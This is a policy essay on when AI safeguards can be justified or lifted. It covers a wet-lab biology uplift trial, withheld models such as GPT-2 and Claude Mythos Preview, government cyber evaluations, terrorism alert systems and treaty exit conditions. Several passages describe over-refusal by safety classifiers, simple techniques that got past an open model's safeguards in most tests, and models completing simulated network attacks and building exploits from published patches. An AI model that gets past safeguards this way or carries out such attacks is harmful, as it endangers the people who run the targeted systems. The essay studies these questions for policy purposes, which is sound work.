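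There were signs that the models helped a little, as the AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Because so few people had finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis afterwards, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

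This trial doesn't show whether biological safeguards are necessary. Both intervals include no effect and even a negative one, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group, four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

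Still, the trial came unusually close to testing Anthropic's threshold. Most participants were undergraduates, and 82% came from science or technology fields, so they had much the same background as the people in Anthropic's definition. They could use Claude Opus 4 but could also switch freely to models from Google and OpenAI, so the result isn't about Opus 4 alone. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, while a real attacker would have to find both and then deploy the weapon.

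### What result would count

A developer can use a trial to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold only if it has said how much help is too much. If Anthropic had defined "significantly assist" as at least tripling the share of novices who complete the core sequence, the trial would have been good evidence that mid-2025 models were below the threshold, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. If Anthropic had instead chosen a 50% increase, the trial would not have shown whether the models were below the threshold, because the interval includes both that increase and no effect.

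A study shows that a model is below or above the threshold only if the whole interval lies on that side of the stated amount of help. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish either, though people often take it as reassuring.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that people would have a better idea of the policy implications if a future trial found a gain of, say, 15 percentage points. Such a gain would more than triple the 6.6% success rate, so the 2025 result is already evidence against an effect of that size for the people and models it tested. A new trial could detect it with about 80 people per group.

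Researchers would then have to relate success in the laboratory to actual harm, as they do with clicks on phishing emails. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a specific estimate, though it is only opinion. Forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

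*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study whose organisers set the threshold before comparing an unreleased model against ordinary internet access. More than 2,000 people registered, and vetting left 527 usable "red teams" (testers who play the part of attackers) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

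Evidence that novices gain nothing from a model would also not show that safeguards are unnecessary against better-trained people. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers moving between disciplines, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can assess the answers. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, partly because experts are difficult to recruit and partly because there is no standard way to score original research.

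### Evidence since the trial

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who had used the internet. The models alone often did better still. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%.

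One explanation for the contrast with the laboratory trial is that chatbots can't teach manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests they needed to watch somebody do the work. But Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis of the participants' transcripts by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that incorrect advice had been frequent. For instance, a mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method where a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

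If bad advice held the novices back, the 2025 result is weaker evidence about current models. Better advice may still not lead to more finished experiments, and only another trial can show whether it does. The 2025 trial was much larger than earlier hands-on studies such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

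### Whether the safeguards can come off again

Anthropic's announcement said that the company was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove or adjust the safeguards and go back to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model hadn't passed the threshold. This is more than the TSA offered when it made passengers take off their shoes. But Anthropic set no date for finishing the evaluation and didn't say what evidence would be enough. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever used this option, or whether any other developer has lowered a model's level after a reassuring result.

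OpenAI has tended to carry its ratings over from one model to the next. In August 2025, it rated a version of GPT-5 as High in biology in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026, it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High "like other recent models", although all the models it compared still scored below the median expert at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A month later, OpenAI extended the High safeguards for cyberattacks from its programming model to a general-purpose one, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

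Starting with the previous model's rating is reasonable because a new model is usually more capable. But a precaution adopted under uncertainty can then become routine without anyone having resolved the uncertainty.

Developers are more willing to lift safeguards for particular users than for a whole model. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules. A vaccine laboratory that applies for an exemption only has to show that it can be trusted, which is much easier than showing that the classifier is unnecessary.

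Anthropic did drop one important commitment. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is and not on what Hong and colleagues found, so competition explains the change better than evidence does.

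A supporter could argue that a pause protects nobody if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. This claim about the pause's effectiveness may be right, but Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that companies which judge risk relative to their competitors could all weaken their standards together. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such a change from a sensible revision unless the company explains it.

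### What the safeguards cost

The most visible drawback is that some legitimate questions go unanswered. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the research behind Anthropic's classifiers, reported that the classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. That is one additional refusal in about 260 requests, and since hardly anybody asks for help with a biological weapon, nearly all of them must have been mistakes. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 more of them.

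Anthropic says it had significantly reduced such errors by the time it launched Opus 4, and it described the added computing as "moderate". OpenAI's cyber safeguards send suspicious requests to an older, less capable model. In *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, OpenAI said it expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Neither description is precise enough for a break-even calculation.

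The errors probably fall most heavily on biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work looks most like an attack. An average over all users therefore understates how much the safeguards hinder the people who might contribute most to defence. Righetti sees this as a reason to introduce safeguards early, because developers need time and customer complaints to reduce the number of scientific questions their models wrongly refuse.

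### Acting before the evidence is in

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, defended the July 2025 rating by saying that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating the model High without definitive evidence and called this kind of precaution essential.

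The case for such safeguards is strongest where, as Bostrom argued, people would have no chance to learn from an error. Stelling and colleagues think AI-enabled biological attacks could fit this description. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that many malicious but otherwise average people would kill on a huge scale if it were easy.

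New models also come out faster than trials can test them. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, which a team of four had spent more than a year preparing. Righetti thinks that developers should build and test safeguards before a trial finds that they are needed, since building the classifiers probably took months. He would accept some delay in the evidence for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards later, which it can't do if it has published the model for anyone to download.

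Critics reply that the danger itself is uncertain. Transformer's article describes the warnings as resting on limited evidence, and quotes the researcher David Manheim, who says the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that a weapon requires a long series of steps, most of them physical, and that all of them must succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole attempt has

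0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

Olvera concludes that help with a few of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. But the same arithmetic means that modest help with every step would add up. If AI multiplied each chance by 1.4, the trial's central estimate for a typical task, the result would be

0.7^7 ≈ 8.2%

which is about ten times as high. The trial itself gives no sign of so large an effect, and the estimate may be wrong, but an improvement that looks small on one task isn't necessarily small for a whole project. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also dispute how much protection the physical steps provide. They say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so it is risky to rely on attackers' inexperience.

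Herley's argument raises a different objection, which applies even if the danger is real. A developer that acts because it can't rule something out may never be able to stop, since a test that finds no danger can always mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, and by the time a good trial is finished there is a newer model to worry about. This is a weak objection to switching safeguards on, particularly when they wrongly refuse only one in several hundred requests, but a stronger one to leaving them on for years without saying what would change the decision. Righetti urges companies to work out in advance which trial results would make safeguards urgent. They could also work out which results would let them relax a safeguard, such as a trial of current models showing uplift below a set limit.

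## Withheld AI models: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A developer that doubts its safeguards can withhold a model entirely. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote plausible text, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software. In both cases, other developers reached or approached similar ability within months, and some let anyone download their models. People can therefore see some of what happens without the restriction, as critics of American airport screening could by looking at Europe.

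### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns).

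OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and didn't claim that it was necessary. It wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It claimed only that the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first, and would give people more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

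OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while selected partners studied how people might misuse it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2. Nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, but larger ones were available by November.

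When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company knew of no one who had done so. It added that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Some misuse could easily have gone unnoticed, because a fake review doesn't carry the name of the model that wrote it. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in 1,000 came from GPT-2. In a million posts, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag 49,950 genuine posts, so fewer than one in 50 flagged posts would be fake. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

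### Unnecessary delay or cheap rehearsal

Critics objected to the decision from the start. EFF, a digital rights group, warned in February 2019 about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. The online magazine The Gradient published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The second article argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people would misuse what they released.

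The events of 2019 mostly favour the critics. Several groups had the ability OpenAI was withholding, and nobody reported the wave of fake text it feared. But OpenAI had never said how much spam or fake news it expected, or by when, so the lack of evidence couldn't show that it was wrong.

Defenders of the delay can reply that it was low-stakes practice for releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI partly took this view. In November it acknowledged that larger models were already out, and said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a test case of a full staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that the process had helped the company anticipate malicious uses, and that OpenAI considered staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

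Withholding GPT-2 was useful as a rehearsal if people later drew on it. In 2019 Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases for their own models. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, was running Anthropic when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in 2026, though the company might have done the same without the precedent. The rehearsal may well have justified the nine-month delay, but OpenAI gave a different reason in February 2019, and a developer could rehearse just as well with a harmless model.

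### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic claimed in *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

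Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models, which Anthropic expected soon. This purpose was more definite than OpenAI's in 2019, because repairing a software flaw removes it permanently, and there was no similarly lasting way to protect the public from fake text.

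Anthropic widened access in steps. On 2 June 2026, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

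Anthropic later gave the public access to the same level of ability through its Fable models, whose safeguards block or limit help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. According to the company's announcements, US export controls made an earlier version, Mythos 5, unavailable for a period before the government approved access for some American organisations. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access. The company relaxed the restriction by vetting more users and adding safeguards, so it never had to decide whether the original restriction had been necessary.

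### What independent tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of the model. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

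The simulated network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May it had completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. But Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had by then completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank two models this close. If both succeeded about half the time, their results would still differ by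 at least three successes in about 26% of such comparisons.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests. It explains that evaluators had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and that the earlier one was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic's partners received was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack, and about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

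### The lag as a natural comparison

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe had followed. This is some evidence that a model of that ability doesn't need to be withheld, but the comparison is limited because a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block users. *Open-weight* models are a better comparison because anyone can download their parameters, run them privately and remove their safeguards, and the developer can't take them back.

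AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI described the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Because the lag is short, a claim such as "this model is too dangerous to release" is soon tested in a way the developer doesn't control. If the claim is right, harm should increase once the same ability is available without restrictions.

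AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend and open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind it, they would take 11 to 14 months to catch up, which would be March 2027 at the earliest.

An open model that may have caught up with Mythos Preview arrived much sooner, when the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced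 a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. NIST estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks, while leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests.

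GLM-5.3 may also have remembered some of its answers. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that when Irregular tested the model's ability to find flaws in public code, the model reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs researchers examined. But it also did well on software it couldn't have seen before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 found 86% of the flaws testers had planted in newly built web applications, and matched or beat all five commercial models in the comparison, which didn't include Mythos.

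### A prediction with a date

Anthropic predicted in its June post that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. By its own account, the first of them arrived early. But the prediction was about what models would be able to do, so it could come true without anyone being harmed. Anthropic had said only that the consequences of such models spreading "could be severe", which nothing can refute because it is a claim about what could happen.

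Others went further. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile governments got hold of the model. This has the form that Herley recommends, because it states a condition under which something must happen. A version that could fail by a known date might read:

*Within six months of the release of an open model that matches Mythos Preview, attackers using open models will shut down a national payment system, a power grid or a large hospital network for at least a day.*

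If GLM-5.3 is a match, the six months end in February 2027. If no such attack happens by then, that would count against the view that Anthropic had to withhold its model to prevent a disaster. Anyone making this prediction also has to define a match in advance. Otherwise, they could cite Anthropic's 12% if an attack occurred and Irregular's 3 out of 13 if none did. One possible test is whether an open model completes AISI's 32-step attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts.

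Lambert's experience shows why "disaster" needs a definition. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine", though with more attacks, if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. That was before "Black October", people's name for a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, and the later news that hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he should have defined "fine" more precisely.

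These events don't yet settle the question. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and disclosures would also rise if defenders searched harder. Lambert himself considers cryptocurrency thefts a poor indicator, because that industry has a very long history of them. It isn't clear how many of October's attacks, if any, involved an open model.

### If nothing happens

If February 2027 passes without a disaster, critics could say that Anthropic never needed to hold the model back. Anthropic could say that its partners used the delay to repair flaws that attackers would have exploited. The absence of a disaster would fit both explanations, so it wouldn't by itself show which was right. Years without a shoe bomb were similarly inconclusive while airline passengers had to remove their shoes.

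How plausible Anthropic's explanation is depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the remaining flaws are repaired on users' machines every three months. After a delay of 4 to 7 months, the share still open would be

0.5^(4/3) ≈ 40% to 0.5^(7/3) ≈ 20%

so the delay would have closed most of them. If it takes a year to repair half of them, between 79% and 67% would still be open, and a quiet winter would owe little to the repairs.

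The known figures are for flaws found, not flaws repaired. Anthropic reported that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but said that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.

Publishing a repair can help attackers until users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The records therefore need to show when users received each repair.

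Project Glasswing also combined withholding the model from the public with paying for a very large search for flaws. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. If so, much of the benefit came from the spending, and Anthropic could have achieved that part without withholding the model.

### Records that would separate the explanations

The most useful comparison would be between software that defenders repaired during the delay and similar software that they didn't, after attackers had a capable open model:

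| Attacks on repaired software | Attacks on similar unrepaired software | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Attackers made little use of the new ability, so the delay mattered little |
| Few | Many | The repairs worked, and the delay provided time for them |
| Many | Many | The delay was too short, or the repairs missed the flaws that mattered |

The two groups would have to be alike in other ways, but Anthropic's partners include some of the world's largest software companies, which attract more attackers and employ more people to stop them. Comparing different products of the same company would avoid part of this problem.

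If companies logged many failed attacks on flaws they had just repaired, the lack of successful attacks is evidence that the repairs protected them, but if they logged hardly any, attackers probably weren't trying.

Incidents traced to open models are the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to collect. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what a customer asked for in their own records, but an attacker who has downloaded GLM-5.3 leaves no such record with Z.ai. Investigators would have to find signs of the model on a machine the attacker used. If they seldom look, finding no incidents will mean as little as it did for GPT-2 in 2019. Agencies that investigate serious break-ins could report each time whether they checked for an AI model and what they found.

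Researchers could test part of Anthropic's explanation without waiting for attacks, by giving an open model the software as it was in April, before the repairs. If the model finds and exploits many of the flaws that the partners have since repaired, the repairs removed real opportunities for attackers. If it finds few, the repairs added little protection against that model. The model might succeed only because its developer had read about the flaws, but testers could avoid this problem by using flaws that were still secret. In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details of many unrepaired flaws. A hash reveals nothing by itself but lets anyone confirm later that the details haven't changed. If Anthropic gave testers the details of flaws that were still secret, they could check whether the open model had found the same ones, and everyone else could verify the list once it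 became public.

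## Alert levels, exit conditions and safety cases: ways to make a measure removable

Even if nobody can show that a security measure is unnecessary, the people who adopt it can decide in advance when it will end. They can give it an expiry date or an *exit condition*, a criterion set beforehand for ending a measure or alert level. The American and British governments have dealt with this problem in their terrorism warnings, and a few researchers have begun to work on it for AI.

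### The American alert that never fell below yellow

On 12 March 2002, six months after 9/11, the White House official Tom Ridge announced a colour-coded terrorism alert system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2005), it had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). Each level was supposed to prompt protective measures, so leaving the level raised could keep those measures in place.

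The US terrorism alert system started at yellow. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System* lists 16 changes between September 2002 and August 2006, eight up and eight down, none of which took any part of the country below yellow. In 2009, FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* described the system as one that "essentially defaults to yellow".

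Officials ended most of the orange alerts. They raised the whole country to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, and returned it to yellow after 10 to 30 days. Their reasons for lowering the level often included a date that had passed, such as the anniversary of 9/11, the end of the Hajj or the Christmas holidays. These alerts had an informal exit condition because the intelligence behind them concerned a particular period. The yellow level rested on a general belief that terrorists might attack, and the passing of a date could not contradict that belief.

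After 2003, officials raised the level only for particular industries. They put financial firms in New York, New Jersey and Washington on orange for 101 days in 2004, and ended the alert partly because there were now "permanent protective measures in place". They ended a 36-day alert for public transport in 2005 for a similar reason.

The last alert in the chronology began on 10 August 2006, when British police broke up a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives. US officials put flights from Britain on red and all other flights on orange. Three days later they lowered flights from Britain to orange. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System*, dated 2 November 2010, still listed orange as the level for airlines.

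### The review of 2009

In 2009 the department asked a task force to review the system. Its leaders were William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, and Fran Townsend, who had advised President Bush on homeland security. They wrote in their summary, which the website Security Debrief reproduced, that the alert level "more easily moves up than comes down" and that "the escalators need to run both ways". The task force found that the public was at best indifferent to the alerts. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but agreed that the system needed substantial reform.

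They recommended a "forcing mechanism" because the department found it institutionally difficult to lower an alert level. Any raised alert would return to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. Of the seven earlier orange alerts that officials had ended completely, only two had lasted 15 days or less. Under this rule, someone would have had to give a reason for continuing the other five and the airline alert.

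When the Homeland Security Advisory Council adopted the report, Webster said that "the burden is on those that want to keep it", according to the council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Herley would also place the burden of proof there, and the task force reached this position without settling whether any alert had been necessary.

However, the task force applied the principle only above a certain level. It also proposed dropping the lowest level and making "guarded" the permanent baseline, arguing that the nation would always have to be on guard after 9/11. This change may have been harmless, since a "guarded" baseline probably imposes little burden, but the task force attached no date or exit condition to its claim of necessity and gave no way to restore the lowest level.

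### Alerts that expire

The department replaced the colours in 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Under this system, officials issue a separate alert for each threat, and the alert ends on the expiry date printed on it unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, a county guide for residents, explains that the Secretary can amend, extend or cancel an alert before that date.

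For years the department issued no alerts. Taylor Grossman (2015), in a Stanford University thesis, described the new system as "silent since its inception". The department later began to issue bulletins, which describe general trends and carry an expiry date, though officials can renew them repeatedly. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* reported on the seventh bulletin since January 2021, which replaced one that hadn't yet expired. Seven bulletins in a row can look much like a permanent yellow alert, but each time someone had to write down why the warning should continue.

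This series eventually ended. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) reports that the last bulletin expired on 24 November 2023 and that the department issued no other until 22 June 2025, after the United States had attacked Iran. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) gave 22 September as its expiry date, and it lapsed then without anyone having to prove that the threat had gone.

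The weakness of this arrangement showed in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February and the department still had no bulletin in force by mid-March. *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade publication HSToday, argued that the risk of retaliation was at least comparable to that of June 2025 and that the lack of a bulletin was becoming harder to justify. The department had partly shut down for lack of funding, and a notice on its website said that nobody was actively managing the site. Javed Ali, a former official interviewed in Salon's *DHS funding lapse fuels fear of domestic attacks* (2026), doubted that the shutdown was the reason and pointed to a Reuters report that the White House had held back a draft.

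An alert can lapse, or never appear, for reasons unrelated to the threat. The public couldn't tell whether a yellow alert under the old system meant danger or habit, and now it can't tell whether the absence of an alert means safety, a budget dispute or a political decision. This may be tolerable for a web bulletin, which officials can replace within hours. An automatic expiry date is riskier for a measure that takes months to rebuild, such as a trained inspection force.

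### Britain's threat level

Britain has repeatedly lowered its terrorism threat level, even though "Threat levels do not have an expiry date", according to the government's web page *Terrorism and national emergencies*. The five levels are low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical.

*Terrorism threat levels*, a table kept by MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, shows reductions in September 2017, November 2019, February 2021 and February 2022. The two periods at severe that began in November 2020 and November 2021 each lasted about three months. The level then stayed at substantial for more than four years. On 30 April 2026, officials raised it to severe again after a stabbing in Golders Green, a part of London with a large Jewish community. According to the Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026), the attack was not the only reason, because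 the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing terrorists had been growing for some time. The banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) shows that the level was still severe on 22 September.

Britain's level probably comes down more readily partly because of who sets it. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), based at MI5's headquarters, sets the level, and the Home Office describes its decisions as independent. JTAC brings together staff from 16 government departments and agencies, according to Black Country Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. In the American system, the officials who lowered an alert were also the ones the public would have blamed for the next attack.

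The British levels also have more definite meanings. The Home Office defines severe as an attack being "highly likely in the next 6 months", which is a prediction with a date. One quiet half-year wouldn't refute it, because something highly likely may still fail to happen. But a series of them would count against the forecasters. Suppose that "highly likely" means an 80% chance, which is an invented figure. If the level stayed at severe for three half-years and no attack occurred in any of them, the forecasts would have had only a

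0.2^3 = 0.8%

chance of turning out that way, if each half-year is independent of the others.

JTAC could reply that a higher level makes the police and public more alert, which prevents some of the attacks JTAC predicted. To allow for this, someone would have to define a serious plot beforehand and count the serious plots that the police stopped as well as the attacks that succeeded.

Since July 2019, when the government combined its ratings for different kinds of terrorism, Britain's national threat level has only moved between substantial and severe. Security measures are also separate from the threat level. When the level rose in April 2026, the government announced another £25 million to protect Jewish communities, bringing that year's total to £58 million, but gave no threat level at which the extra spending would stop.

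### Ending an international limit on AI

The most detailed treatment of exit conditions for AI is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which covers a hypothetical agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Finke asks what conditions should allow the parties to raise the cap, and calls these *relaxation conditions*. Conditions that end the agreement altogether are *termination conditions*.

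Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none that set conditions under which its limits would become unnecessary. They mostly specify how long they last and how a dissatisfied country can leave. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons, lasted 15 years with an option to extend, and let either side withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

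Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria and puts accuracy first, meaning whether a condition would be met only when the risk had really fallen. Next comes how much freedom the condition leaves to countries, which may refuse to sign the agreement, or may break it, if they have too little. After that come how easily everyone could verify that the condition had been met, and whether it has worked in some earlier treaty. None of the main options rates high on all of the first three:

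| What would allow the limit to be raised | Accuracy | Freedom left to countries | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | Medium | High |
| The world is better prepared, for instance through safety research | High | Medium | Medium |
| A single global project takes over AI development | Medium | Low | High |

An end date for an agreement is easy to check but has no connection with the danger. If the agreement instead ends once the signatories are better prepared, which is what they actually want, somebody has to certify that they are. Finke considers a council of experts, who might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. A government could reject their answer because it worries more about unemployment than about rogue AI systems, or because it is more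 or less cautious than they are, so it might refuse to sign an agreement that let them decide.

The council could instead judge something narrower, such as whether a capable model had withstood attempts to make it produce harmful answers. In a test Finke recounts, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the first test its exit condition, the signatories would have relaxed the limit based on a claim that was about to be refuted.

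Finke calls the absence of incidents weak evidence. If nothing goes wrong under the limits, it is still far from clear that development without them would be safe. Judging the shoe rule by the years in which it was in force has the same problem. Treating the absence of incidents as grounds for ending the agreement also gives anyone who wants to keep it a reason to stage one. A "medium" rating for accuracy seems too high.

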